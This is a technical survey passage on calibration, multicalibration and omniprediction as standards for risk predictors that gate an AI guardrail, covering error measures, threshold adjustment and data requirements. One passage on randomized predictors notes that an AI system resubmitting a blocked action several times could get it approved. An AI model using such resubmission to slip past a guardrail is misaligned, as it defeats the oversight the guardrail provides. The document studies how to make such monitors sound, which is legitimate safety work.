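As s and t approach a single value v, this becomes ordinary calibration at v. (To cover a prediction of exactly 1, we include an operator who allows everything.) Conversely, a calibrated predictor satisfies the condition at every threshold. So for yes/no outcomes, requiring a correctly known loss at every threshold is equivalent to requiring calibration, and the two standards differ only when we allow some error.

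Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure of error suited to thresholds. Their cutoff calibration error is

the largest value of | E[ (y − p(x)) · 1(p(x) in I) ] | over all intervals I.

Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the cutoff error lets errors within an interval cancel. The earlier forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced values, each off by 0.01, so its ECE is 0.01. If the errors alternate between too high and too low, the cutoff error is only 0.0001, because at most one error in any interval is left uncancelled. If every value is too low, the cutoff error is also 0.01.

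The cutoff error limits how much an operator could gain by moving the threshold. If she lowers it from t to s, the guardrail also blocks actions with predictions between s and t. Her expected gain is h · E[ (y − t) · 1(s ≤ p(x) < t) ]. Since these predictions are below t, the gain can't exceed h · E[ (y − p(x)) · 1(s ≤ p(x) < t) ], which is at most h times the cutoff error. The same argument works for raising the threshold. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound of twice the cutoff error for any monotone remapping of the predictions.

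The gap between predicted and true loss is also at most h times the cutoff error. Calibration gives a user two guarantees, which Gopalan and colleagues call "no surprises" and "no regrets". A small cutoff error gives an approximate version of both, provided the operator's only alternative is another threshold.

A low error on a smoother measure of calibration doesn't protect a user with a sharp threshold. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of cases are certain to be yes and the rest are certain to be no. The predictor gives the yes cases a probability slightly below 0.75 and the no cases a probability slightly above it, so a user with a threshold of 0.75 gets every case wrong. The error is almost zero on a smooth measure, but the cutoff error is about 0.19.

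One can also estimate the cutoff error from n labelled cases, with an uncertainty that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can estimate ECE reliably for every predictor and every source of data. By their analysis, repairing a guardrail's predictions with isotonic regression brings the cutoff error towards zero as the data grow, whereas Platt scaling may leave them miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

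### A million actions and 198 harms

None of this helps if the dangerous actions have the same prediction as the harmless ones. Suppose a guardrail with t = 0.001 screens 1,000,000 actions. It blocks 10,000 and allows 990,000, each with a predicted harm probability of 0.0002. The expected number of harms is 198, and 198 occur, so the condition holds exactly. The operator correctly predicts her total loss, which is 10,000b for the refusals and 198,000b for the harms.

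All 198 harms may nevertheless fall among 1,000 easily recognisable actions, such as those that change permissions on a shared database. Those actions then have a true risk of 0.198, or 198 times the refusal threshold, and the other 989,000 allowed actions are harmless. If the guardrail had blocked the 1,000 as well, the total loss would have been 11,000b instead of 208,000b. Changing the threshold can't achieve this, because all 990,000 allowed actions have the same prediction. Ordinary calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, because actions with that prediction do cause harm at the predicted rate of 0.0002.

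Multicalibration on the group can reveal the error if the tolerance is small enough. The average error within the group is 0.1978, but the group holds only a thousandth of all actions. Weighted by that share, the error is 0.0001978, and the predictor passes at any tolerance above that.

A predictor that passes at a stricter tolerance γ must give the group an average prediction of at least 0.198 − γ/0.001. If all the group's members have the same prediction, a tolerance below 0.000197 puts that prediction above 0.001, and the guardrail blocks them. The correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, in the form described earlier, raises the prediction by only about 0.0002 per shift, so it needs five shifts to cross the threshold. Roth's version raises it to 0.198 in one step.

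With a million actions, a tolerance of 0.01 permits 10,000 harms beyond the number predicted, so the guardrail could predict 198 harms, allow 10,198 and still pass. At 1,000b each, the additional harms would cause ten times the loss of blocking every action. In general, a weighted error of γ can mean an unexpected loss of γ·h per action, which equals b·γ/t. If γ is larger than t, the guarantee allows a greater loss than blocking every action would cause.

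### Why absolute error says little about rare harms

A test with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 can't distinguish a prediction of 0.000001 from a true risk of 0.001, because they differ by less than 0.001. But the true risk is 1,000 times the prediction, so over a million actions the operator would expect one harm and see about 1,000.

Absolute tolerances work well enough for probabilities near the middle of the range. Few people would act differently if a forecaster said 30% and the truth were 31%. Near zero, the same one-point error can be the difference between an action that is safe enough to repeat thousands of times and one that will cause harm within a few hundred attempts.

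One could instead require that harms exceed the prediction by no more than a fixed factor. None of the papers states this requirement for guardrails, but we can write it in the same form as multicalibration. Let C be a class of functions c(x, p(x)) with values between 0 and 1 that equal 0 on all blocked actions. For a factor k, such as 2, and a small allowance γ, we require

E[ c · y ] ≤ k · E[ c · p(x) ] + γ for every c in C.

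The requirement is one-sided, because a group with fewer harms than predicted never violates it. For the recognisable group in the example, the left-hand side is 0.000198 and 2 · E[ c · p(x) ] is 0.0000004, so the predictor fails unless γ is nearly 0.0002 or more. A γ of 0.00001 would permit ten extra harms per million actions.

The allowance can't be zero when we estimate the averages from a sample. In a group of 1,000 actions with a correct prediction of 0.0002, the expected number of harms is 0.2, so a single harm occurring by chance would be five times the expected number. Large relative errors are still easy to detect once we know which group to examine. If we label 50 actions drawn at random from the dangerous group, we should find about ten harms, whereas the prediction implies 0.01.

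If the operator cares only about whether the guardrail makes the right decisions, a different requirement fits better:

E[ c · (y − t) ] ≤ γ for every c in C.

The left-hand side multiplied by h is the amount per action that the guardrail would save by blocking group c. For the dangerous group, the left-hand side is 0.000197, which gives the saving of 197,000b over a million actions calculated above. This version accepts a prediction of 0.000001 for an action whose true risk is 0.0005, because the guardrail should allow the action at either probability.

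Like the decision loss of Hu and Wu, this requirement ignores errors that wouldn't change a decision. But an operator whose predictor makes only such errors could still see 500 times as many harms as she expected. If she has to budget for harms, or buy insurance against them, she needs the relative requirement as well. (The log-odds rule that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI also measures risk in relative terms.)

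### Forbidding only underestimates

Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have reasons to treat caution and overconfidence differently. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) states a one-sided condition for events that are either safe or unsafe. If a model calls states safe with probability p, they should turn out to be safe at least that often. For a guardrail, the equivalent is

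E[ y | p(x) = v ] ≤ v for every value v below t.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) presents a pass/fail test of this kind for forecasts of quantities, such as the position of a robot near a cliff. A forecast includes an interval that should contain the true position with, say, 95% probability. The test fails the model if the intervals contain the true position too rarely, but not if they are wider than necessary, since wide intervals only make the robot keep further from the edge.

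No real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data, a test of exact calibration will reject any model that is even slightly overconfident. Valentin therefore allows a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. This seems sensible for a 95% interval. But suppose a model claims that an action is safe with 99.9% probability. With a tolerance of 0.01, it passes if such actions are safe 98.9% of the time, so harm can be 11 times as frequent as claimed. With a tolerance of 0.05, it can be 51 times as frequent. For rare harms, this kind of test needs a relative tolerance instead of an absolute one.

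If a model fails, Valentin recommends widening all its intervals until it passes. The corresponding repair for a guardrail is to multiply every predicted risk by the same factor. This always errs on the side of safety, but it doesn't change how the actions rank by predicted risk. Raising the predictions for the 1,000 dangerous actions in the example to their true risk would require multiplying all predictions by 990, and the guardrail would then refuse every action. Correcting the predictions for that group alone would block only those 1,000 actions.

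Valentin also warns that a model can pass the test on average while being overconfident where its predicted uncertainty is lowest, and suggests repeating the test at different levels of predicted uncertainty. A guardrail's auditor should similarly test the actions with the lowest predicted risks separately, because the guardrail allows those most readily.

A one-sided standard needs a limit on excessive caution, as the cautious bound on harm does. The operator can count the refusals and decide whether the total loss they cause is acceptable, though she can't directly measure how many were unnecessary.

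### Moving the threshold to allow for errors

The operator can allow for known errors by changing the threshold instead of correcting the predictions. Rothblum and Yona work out how far to move it when the frequency of harm at each predicted value may differ from the prediction by up to α. They choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the largest reduction in loss that the operator could have achieved with any other threshold.

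Consider an action with a predicted risk of p. If the guardrail allows it, the worst case is a true risk of p + α, and the regret is h·(p + α − t). If the guardrail blocks it, the worst case is a true risk of p − α, and the regret is h·(t − p + α). The two regrets are equal at p = t, so the threshold stays at t as long as p − α is not negative there. When p is below α, the true risk can fall only to 0, so the regret from blocking is at most h·t. It is then better to block whenever p + α − t is at least t, so the threshold becomes 2t − α.

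For a guardrail whose costs imply a threshold of 0.001, Rothblum and Yona's theorem gives the following values.

| Largest error at any prediction | Threshold to use |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| 0.002 or more | 0, so the guardrail blocks everything |

An absolute guarantee therefore helps such a guardrail only if the largest error is less than twice the threshold. A predictor with a maximum error of 0.01 would be accurate enough for most purposes, but here the operator minimizes her worst-case regret by ignoring it and refusing every action.

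The result is more restrictive if she knows only that the ECE is at most α, because a few predictions may then have much larger errors. Once α exceeds t by even a tenth of a percent, the best threshold drops to the lowest value the predictor can use, and the guardrail blocks every action with a prediction above that value.

Rothblum and Yona tested adjusted thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A logistic regression model predicted deaths well overall but was less well calibrated for patients whose oxygen levels had been low at or before admission. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than not using it. Adjusting the thresholds for an ECE of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, allowing for such a large error made decisions worse, so the method depends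 on a realistic estimate of α. Death was also far more common among these patients than the harms a guardrail would usually screen for.

The adjustment doesn't solve the problem of the 1,000 dangerous actions, because that predictor has no calibration error at any predicted value. Rothblum and Yona suggest applying their method to multicalibrated predictors to limit the worst-case regret in each group. For a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001, this would require an average error below 0.002 within every group that matters. For a group containing a thousandth of all actions, the weighted tolerance would be 0.000002.

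Guarantees near a threshold can be hard to obtain even for a model that performs well. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) examines a medical model with a referral threshold of 5%, 50 times the threshold in the guardrail example. Judging from the paper's figures, only about 0.6% of people had the event. On a separate set of outcomes from 2014, the model was close to perfectly calibrated by the usual summary measures. It flagged half of the people who had the event, and about one in five of the people it flagged had it. But its uncertainty bands were too wide to certify the referral decisions.

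## Serving users whose decisions are not known in advance

Unlike the builder of a guardrail, the builder of a general-purpose model usually can't test its predictions against one known decision. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. People may use it to decide whether she can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. Somebody may also later develop a treatment with risks that nobody considered when training the model.

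Decision calibration can cover unknown losses if the number of actions is limited, but it compares a user's result only with other ways of acting on the same predictions. U-calibration covers every bounded loss but compares the forecaster only with a constant forecast. Omniprediction is stricter and requires one predictor to serve each user about as well as the best model in a benchmark class, even if somebody picks that model specifically for the user's loss.

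### One predictor for many losses

Let L be a class of losses and C a benchmark class of models, each of which looks at a case x and directly chooses an action c(x). A predictor p is an omnipredictor for L and C with error δ if, for every loss ℓ in L and every model c in C,

E[ ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ] ≤ E[ ℓ(y, c(x)) ] + δ,

where k is the best response for ℓ. The user needs only her own loss and the prediction, and no further data. The true probabilities p* meet this standard for all losses and all benchmarks with δ = 0, so the difficulty is to find a predictor that meets it and that we can also learn.

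Training a model for one loss and then adjusting its outputs isn't enough to serve every user. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of a yes is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user who acts when the chance is at least 50% should act when x₁ is at least x₂, so she can decide from the sign of the score x₁ − x₂. The cases (0.1, 0.3) and (0.8, 1.0) both have a score of −0.2, but their chances of a yes are 25% and 44%. A user who acts when the chance is at least 30% should act only in the second case, and no recalibration of the score can separate the two. An omnipredictor for the benchmark class that contains only x₁ and x₂ comes close to the lowest possible loss for both users.

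### A hospital and a photo site

Suppose a model predicts whether installing a software update will cause an outage. A hospital and a photo-sharing site each use it to decide whether to install or postpone the same 1,000 updates. Postponing an update does 1 unit of harm to either of them, while an outage does 10 units of harm to the hospital and 2 to the photo site. The hospital should therefore postpone an update when the chance of an outage is at least 10%, and the photo site should postpone when it is at least 50%.

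The benchmark is a simple rule that postpones all 400 large updates. The predictor is multicalibrated on large and small updates, so at each predicted value, both kinds cause outages at the predicted rate. The table gives the total loss from following the predictions and from following the rule.

| Predicted chance | Updates (large) | Hospital, predictions | Hospital, rule | Photo site, predictions | Photo site, rule |
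|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 (200) | 300 | 400 | 60 | 240 |
| 20% | 300 (140) | 300 | 460 | 120 | 204 |
| 60% | 100 (60) | 100 | 300 | 100 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 (400) | 700 | 1,160 | 280 | 552 |

The hospital postpones all 300 updates in the middle group and the photo site installs them all. Both do better than the rule, which postpones 140 and installs 160. The 140 are no riskier than the 160, so for each user the rule takes the worse action on about half of the group.

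Ordinary calibration wouldn't guarantee this. If all 60 outages in the middle group came from large updates, the 20% prediction would still be calibrated, but the rule would cost the hospital 140 on that group instead of 460.

### Why multicalibration is enough for convex losses

Gopalan and colleagues prove the general result for models whose action can be any number, such as a dose. They require the loss to be convex in the action and Lipschitz, meaning that changing the action by one unit changes the loss by at most a constant B. Their proof starts with all the cases that share one predicted value v, and any benchmark model c.

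1. Average c's actions over the cases that turn out yes, and separately over those that turn out no. Replacing each action with the average for its outcome can't raise the total loss, because the loss is convex. No real model could make this replacement, since it requires knowing the outcome, but it gives a lower limit on c's loss.
2. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal. If c chose higher actions for the yes cases, its actions would be correlated with the errors y − v, which multicalibration rules out. We can therefore replace both averages with a single action, and the Lipschitz condition keeps the change in loss small.
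3. Now c takes the same action in all these cases, and a fraction v of them turn out yes. The best single action is the best response to v, which is what a user of p already does.

Summing over all predicted values gives an omniprediction error of at most 2αB. Here α is an upper bound on the covariance between c(x) and y among cases with the same prediction, averaged over predictions. The result extends to weighted sums of benchmark models, with an error that grows with the total weight. It doesn't extend in general to non-convex losses, or to rules that act when c(x) passes a cutoff.

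The constant B matters a great deal when harm is rare. If we treat a guardrail's action as the probability of blocking, a refusal threshold of 0.001 makes B 999 times the loss from a refusal. The permitted error 2αB then exceeds the loss from blocking everything unless α is below about 0.0005. A builder can serve unknown users without knowing their loss functions, but still has to decide how large a loss the guarantee should cover.

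### Using simulated outcomes to get there more cheaply

Multicalibration isn't the only way to get an omnipredictor. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* starts from the fact that p is exactly right about outcomes simulated from p. For simulated outcomes ỹ, the best response to p therefore does at least as well as every benchmark model, whatever the loss. If real outcomes give the same comparison, p is an omnipredictor. Loss outcome indistinguishability (loss OI) requires that the average of

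ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x)))

change by at most ε when we replace y with ỹ, for every loss in L and every model in C.

Loss OI is stronger than omniprediction because it lets a user calculate from the predictions alone how much she would gain or lose by switching to c. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee loss OI. The paper constructs a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that fails loss OI by 4/9 for a loss based on the fourth power of the error.

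Loss OI follows from two simpler conditions. Decision OI requires the predicted loss of the user's own best response to match its true loss. Hypothesis OI requires the same for every benchmark model. Write ∂ℓ(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a) for the extra loss that a yes brings to someone who took action a. Since ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + y · ∂ℓ(a), the two conditions become

E[ (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(k(p(x))) ] ≈ 0 and E[ (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(c(x)) ] ≈ 0.

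Decision OI weights the errors by a function of the prediction alone, so calibration implies it. Hypothesis OI weights them by a function of the case alone, so it is a form of multiaccuracy. Neither condition requires tests that combine a group with a predicted value, although multicalibration does. The paper calls the combination of calibration and multiaccuracy "calibrated multiaccuracy".

For the hospital, ∂ℓ is 0 if it postpones an update and 10 if it installs one. The hospital is therefore sure to do at least as well by acting on the predictions as by following the rule about large updates if the predicted total number of outages is correct both for the updates the hospital installs and for those the rule would install.

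How much multiaccuracy a builder needs depends on the losses and the benchmark.

| Losses | Benchmark models | Multiaccuracy needed, besides calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded loss | Yes/no rules | On the rules themselves |
| Losses used in linear and logistic regression, and their relatives | Any bounded models | On the models themselves |
| Lipschitz losses, convex or not | Any bounded models | On every set of cases where c(x) falls in a given narrow interval |
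| Any bounded loss | Any bounded models | On every bounded function of c(x) |

Other types of outcomes are harder to handle. For numerical outcomes, *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) also combines calibration with multiaccuracy to cover all convex Lipschitz losses, but its algorithm's running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

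### Why neither half works alone

A constant prediction of the base rate is calibrated but may do worse than a benchmark model. A predictor that is multiaccurate but not calibrated can do just as badly. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with as few as three random bits. The outcome to predict is the third bit, and the tests depend only on how many of the bits are 1. A predictor that reports the first bit passes every test, because the tests don't depend on which bits are 1. But it is right only half the time, while a majority vote of the three bits is right 75% of the time.

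The problem shows up as miscalibration, since only half of the predictions of 100% come true. Recalibrating turns every prediction into 50%. These predictions are calibrated but not multiaccurate, because a yes is more likely when more of the bits are 1. Correcting that error produces a predictor whose probability of a yes is the share of bits that are 1. It is both calibrated and multiaccurate.

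The algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy alternates between correcting errors on the tests and recalibrating. Like the multicalibration algorithm, it stops because both steps lower squared error. Searching for a test that the predictor fails takes most of the computing. If each successful search returns a test whose correlation with the errors is at least σ, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/σ² searches, as many as for multiaccuracy alone. The multicalibration algorithm in the same comparison needs on the order of 1/(α²σ⁴). If α and σ are both 0.1, that is 100 searches versus a million, ignoring constants. These are the best known upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller.

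In preliminary experiments with several common losses, a predictor built this way in fewer than 100 lines of code always did about as well as the best linear model for each loss, and sometimes better. But *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* proves that fitting a single linear score and recalibrating it once cannot always achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, if the recalibration preserves the order of the scores.

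### What omniprediction requires and what it doesn't

Nearly all known methods for building omnipredictors rely on some form of multiaccuracy or multicalibration. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that omniprediction requires neither, and that an omnipredictor's average prediction can even differ from the average outcome.

In their example, each case is a string of random bits, the answer is yes if the number of 1s is odd, and each benchmark model reads a single bit. A single bit gives no information about the answer, so a constant prediction of 50% is multicalibrated and therefore an omnipredictor for convex Lipschitz losses. If the prediction is raised to 100% wherever the answer is yes, the new predictor is still an omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the true probability never raises a user's expected loss. But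 its average prediction is 75%, although only half of the answers are yes, and the answer is always no where it still predicts 50%.

We can also lower the predictions to 0% wherever the answer is no, which brings the average down to 25%. If a yes means harm, an operator who adds up the predictions for 1,000 cases expects 250 harms, but 500 occur. So omniprediction guarantees competitive decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that users know how large their losses from those decisions will be.

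Loss OI does guarantee this, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that it requires both halves of calibrated multiaccuracy, in the versions that match the losses. Their proof uses a neutral action, whose loss is the same whether the outcome is yes or no. If the benchmark includes a model that always takes this action, that model's loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes, so its loss OI test reduces to decision OI. Hypothesis OI for the other models then follows, with twice the tolerance. For a guardrail, blocking is a neutral action if every refusal has the same loss. In that case, loss OI implies that the number of harms from allowed actions is close to the number predicted, which is the condition decision calibration gives for a guardrail.

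Full multicalibration is necessary only for a stronger version, swap omniprediction, in which the rival can use a different benchmark model for each predicted value. In the update example, suppose that the 160 small updates with a prediction of 20% cause 6 outages instead of 32. The large updates with that prediction cause 26 more than before, and opposite errors at the other predicted values keep the totals for small and large updates right. The predictor is still calibrated and multiaccurate, and the hospital still loses 700 by following it and 1,160 by following the rule. But if the hospital used both an update's size and its prediction, it could install those 160 small updates and lose 60, instead of postponing them and losing 160. Multicalibration rules out this avoidable loss of 100.

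Even calibrated multiaccuracy may be more than a builder needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that achieving both multiaccuracy and a low expected calibration error (ECE) takes more data in the worst case than omniprediction for every user with bounded payoffs. A builder can verify a low ECE only if many cases share each predicted value, but multiaccuracy may require many different values. In their experiments, which include a sales forecasting task, methods that aim for calibration and multiaccuracy did worse than methods that aim directly for omniprediction.

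Casacuberta and colleagues reply that this conflict depends on measuring calibration by ECE. Earlier work by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim avoids it by requiring calibration only under weightings that come from proper losses. Those weightings never rise as the prediction rises, so each is a mixture of simple cutoffs. A predictor with a small cutoff calibration error therefore has a small calibration error under all of them. This weaker form of calibration seems worth keeping for a safety-critical predictor, because without it an omnipredictor can badly misstate the number of harms.

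### Matching a benchmark without being right

Omniprediction guarantees only that no benchmark model does much better than the predictor. If no model in the class can distinguish the questions with a 35% risk from those with a 5% risk, the constant prediction of 20% is an omnipredictor, even though a guardrail can't use it to block only the riskier half. A multicalibrated predictor sometimes does much better than its benchmark, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

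Enlarging the benchmark class makes the guarantee stronger but harder to achieve. Gibbs and Tibshirani consider the class of all possible models. They show that if the predictor p differs from the true probabilities p* by an average distance d, some user with bounded payoffs loses at least d²/210 by relying on p instead of p*, and no user loses more than 2d. Serving every user almost perfectly therefore requires learning the true probabilities, which is infeasible when cases have many features.

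### Reusing a world model

None of these papers discusses world models, though Gibbs and Tibshirani do mention language models whose users need to know how likely an answer is to contain an error. The papers' results suggest that a builder can leave the users' losses open but has to choose in advance the outcome, the benchmark class and a limit on how large a loss a mistake can cause. A model that predicts whether an update causes an outage can serve a hospital, a photo site and an insurer, but its guarantees don't cover someone who needs to know whether the outage will last more than an hour. Users who care about a rare disaster are the most likely to have losses above the limit.

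Calibrated multiaccuracy on a set of fixed yes/no rules is provably enough for users who act on the prediction alone and would otherwise follow one of those rules, if the tolerance is small relative to the loss from a mistake. It may not be enough for users who combine the prediction with other facts about the case, as the hospital could with the size of an update.

An experiment could measure how much the choice between calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration matters in practice. Researchers would correct two copies of the same world model with the same labelled data, one for each property. People who had no part in building the model would then supply the decisions, including some with very low refusal thresholds. For each decision and each copy, the researchers would train a rival model that sees both the case and the copy's prediction, then compare the losses of the rival and the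 copy on new cases. If the rivals improve on the two copies by similar amounts, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for those users. If they improve much more on the copy with calibrated multiaccuracy, multicalibration may be worth the extra effort.

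## How much data and computing each standard needs

The extra resources that multicalibration needs are mostly labelled data and computing time. The table compares the standards in terms of an error tolerance ε. For multicalibration, ε is the limit on each group's expected calibration error (ECE) multiplied by the group's share of all cases. For the other standards, ε is the limit on the average weighted error. N is the number of groups or tests, and m is the number of different values the predictor uses. The entries leave out constants and powers of log(1/ε).

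| Standard | Labelled cases to reach it | Labelled cases to check a given predictor | What the computer has to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | m/ε² | Nothing |
| Decision calibration (yes/no outcomes, few actions) | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Ways of dividing predictions among actions |
| Multiaccuracy, or outcome indistinguishability (OI) | log N / ε² | log N / ε² | The tests |
| Omniprediction | log N / ε² | log N / ε² | The tests that guarantee it |
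| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ + log N / ε² | (m + log N) / ε² | The groups and, when checking, 2^m patterns of signs |
| Swap multicalibration | log N / ε³ | m · log N / ε² | The groups, separately at each predicted value |
| Multicalibration for two linked properties | 1/ε⁴ + log N / ε² | (m + log N) / ε² | As for multicalibration |

The cautious Bayesian bound has no row in the table because its guarantee holds with any amount of data. More data only make the bound less cautious. Most of the computing it needs is for the posterior.

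### Why calibration alone is cheap

Predicting the base rate for every case satisfies both calibration and decision calibration, so a builder can meet either standard by estimating one frequency. Estimating it to within ε takes about 1/ε² labelled cases, because the uncertainty in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Checking somebody else's predictor for calibration can take more data than checking it for decision calibration. The predictor may use m different values, and checking calibration means estimating a separate frequency for each one. Checking decision calibration requires only a few averages, one for each action.

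Multicalibration with only a few groups takes little data and computing too. Three overlapping groups divide the cases into at most eight cells, and predicting the observed frequency in each cell is enough. But each further group can double the number of cells, so this method needs up to 2^N/ε² cases for N groups. At ε = 0.01, this already exceeds 1/ε³ with seven groups.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ cases are enough for multicalibration when the number of groups is at most a fixed power of 1/ε. It also proves that, in the worst case, this many are necessary even if the number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a matching rate for predictions made one at a time. Ignoring constants, multicalibration needs 1,000 cases at ε = 0.1, 1 million at 0.01 and 1 billion at 0.001, compared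 with 100, 10,000 and 1 million for calibration.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose a predictor uses K evenly spaced values. Rounding to these values causes an error of about 1/K. With n labelled cases, each value has about n/K of them, so its frequency is uncertain by about √(K/n). The total error is therefore about

1/K + √(K/n).

The two terms balance when K is about n^(1/3), which makes the error about n^(−1/3). For an error of 0.01, the predictor needs about 100 values with 10,000 cases each, or 1 million cases in total.

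A predictor that only has to be calibrated can use fewer distinct values and so need less data. The proof of the lower bound for multicalibration uses groups that rule this out. It divides the population into about 1/ε equally common types of case, whose true probabilities rise steadily from one type to the next. Each probability is also shifted by about ε in an unknown direction. Because the probabilities rise, any single predicted value is too high for all types below some point and too low for all types above it. Combinations of the groups can approximate a split at any such point, so the errors on the two sides can't cancel. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore be close to the truth for nearly every type, which reveals the direction of nearly every shift. Detecting a shift of ε takes about 1/ε² cases of that type, and there are about 1/ε types, so the total is about 1/ε³ cases.

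This is a worst case, and a builder may need less data if the true probabilities follow a simpler pattern. But it isn't very strange, since it requires only that risk rise with a single feature.

Multicalibration needs more data than OI, even though it is equivalent to passing OI tests, because it requires so many of them. ECE adds up the sizes of the errors at all K predicted values, regardless of sign, so limiting it for one group takes 2^K tests, one for each way of assigning +1 or −1 to the values. For N groups, the logarithm of the number of tests is about K + log N. With K = 1/ε, the OI rate becomes the multicalibration rate. Omniprediction avoids the extra factor because it needs only multiaccuracy and calibration at simple cutoffs.

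The number of tests can even be infinite. For distinguishers that see only the case and the outcome, *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces log N with the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of cases on which the tests can vary independently by a noticeable amount. The paper presents OI as a way to use scarce data well. For example, a self-driving car's obstacle detector with a 1% error rate might make all its errors on parked vehicles and none on leaves. If there is too little data to lower the overall error, a builder can still choose tests that concentrate on the vehicles.

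Multicalibration needs far more data when groups are small. To keep the ECE below 0.05 in a group with 1% of the cases, ε has to be 0.0005, which raises the number of labelled cases required, about 1/ε³, to 8 billion. Most of that data goes toward making predictions for the large groups far more accurate than anyone needs. If we treat the small group as a population of its own, the same theorem requires about 8,000 labelled cases from it, or 800,000 if we sample from the whole population. A builder who knows which small groups matter should therefore collect extra labels from them.

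### From 2017 to deterministic predictors in 2026

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first gave a bound of log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶) labelled cases, where α is the error allowed inside a group, γ is the smallest group's share and |C| is the number of groups. The bound was so high partly because each check in the correction algorithm depends on the results of earlier ones, so the algorithm can overfit its sample. They limited this overfitting with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single case has much influence on the results, and lowered the bound to log|C|/(α^5.5 · γ^1.5). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound drops from 64 trillion cases to 28 million, before multiplying by log|C|.

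In the measure used here, their algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases. Later algorithms reduced this to 1/ε⁴ and then 1/ε³, but they produce randomized predictors. They go through the sample case by case, update a prediction rule after each one, and return the average of all the rules. The result is a probability distribution over predictions, and the predictor draws a new prediction from it each time. The best deterministic predictors still needed about 1/ε⁶ cases, or a trillion at ε = 0.01.

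Noarov and Roth closed this gap in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (June 2026). They object to randomized predictors because two identical people can receive different scores, which makes decisions harder to audit and reproduce. Randomization would also make a guardrail easier to get past, though they don't discuss this use. If the predicted risk of an action falls below the refusal threshold a third of the time, an AI system that submits the action five times has an 87% chance of getting it approved.

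A randomized predictor can lose its calibration if we draw one prediction for each case and keep it. Suppose there are only two cases, equally common, and the answer is always no for the first and always yes for the second. For the first case, the predictor gives 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it gives 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the cases given 1/3 turn out yes, as do two thirds of those given 2/3. But if we fix one of these two values for each case, the ECE is at least 1/6, whichever values we fix.

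The effects of fixing predictions average out over the population when each case is rare, and the sample shows how often the outcome is yes when a case is common. Noarov and Roth use both facts by computing a confidence interval for each case in the sample and requiring its predictions to stay near that interval. Common cases get narrow intervals, so fixing their predictions changes little. Separate rules for common and rare cases would have needed about 1/ε⁵ labels. The simple method may be good enough for a world model, because detailed descriptions of proposed actions rarely repeat exactly.

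### Why "every efficiently identifiable group" is out of reach

The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, N, so even a huge class of groups needs few extra labels. With one group for each of the 2^1000 programs that are 1,000 bits long, Noarov and Roth's bound at ε = 0.01 is about 8 million cases. But algorithms that achieve this rate go through the groups one by one, which is infeasible for a class this large.

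Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner receives cases with yes/no labels and is guaranteed that some rule in a class C matches the labels noticeably more often than chance. It must find a rule, in C or not, that also beats chance, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that the labels needn't follow any rule in C exactly.

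An algorithm for this problem can do the search that multicalibration requires. We give it the predictor's errors as labels, weighted by predicted value. If the predictor fails on some group, that group's rule correlates with the errors, so the algorithm must find a function that also correlates with them. Shifting the predictions along this function lowers squared error, even if the function doesn't correspond to any group in C.

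Conversely, anyone who can learn a multicalibrated predictor for C can match the accuracy of the best rule in C. Suppose the best rule matches the labels 60% of the time. Let c be +1 where the rule answers yes and −1 where it answers no. Then E[ c·(y − ½) ] = 0.1. If p is exactly multicalibrated for C, E[ c·(p(x) − ½) ] is also 0.1, so the predictions must differ from ½ by at least 0.1 on average. Because p is calibrated, a rule that answers yes whenever p(x) is above ½, and no otherwise, is right with a probability of ½ plus that average difference, which is at least 60%.

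Agnostic learning is known to be hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that any general multicalibration algorithm needs time of at least |C|^t for some constant t > 0. If t were 0.1, the algorithm would need at least about 10³⁰ steps for the class of 1,000-bit programs. A builder therefore has to use a smaller class, preferably one that some learning method can search well.

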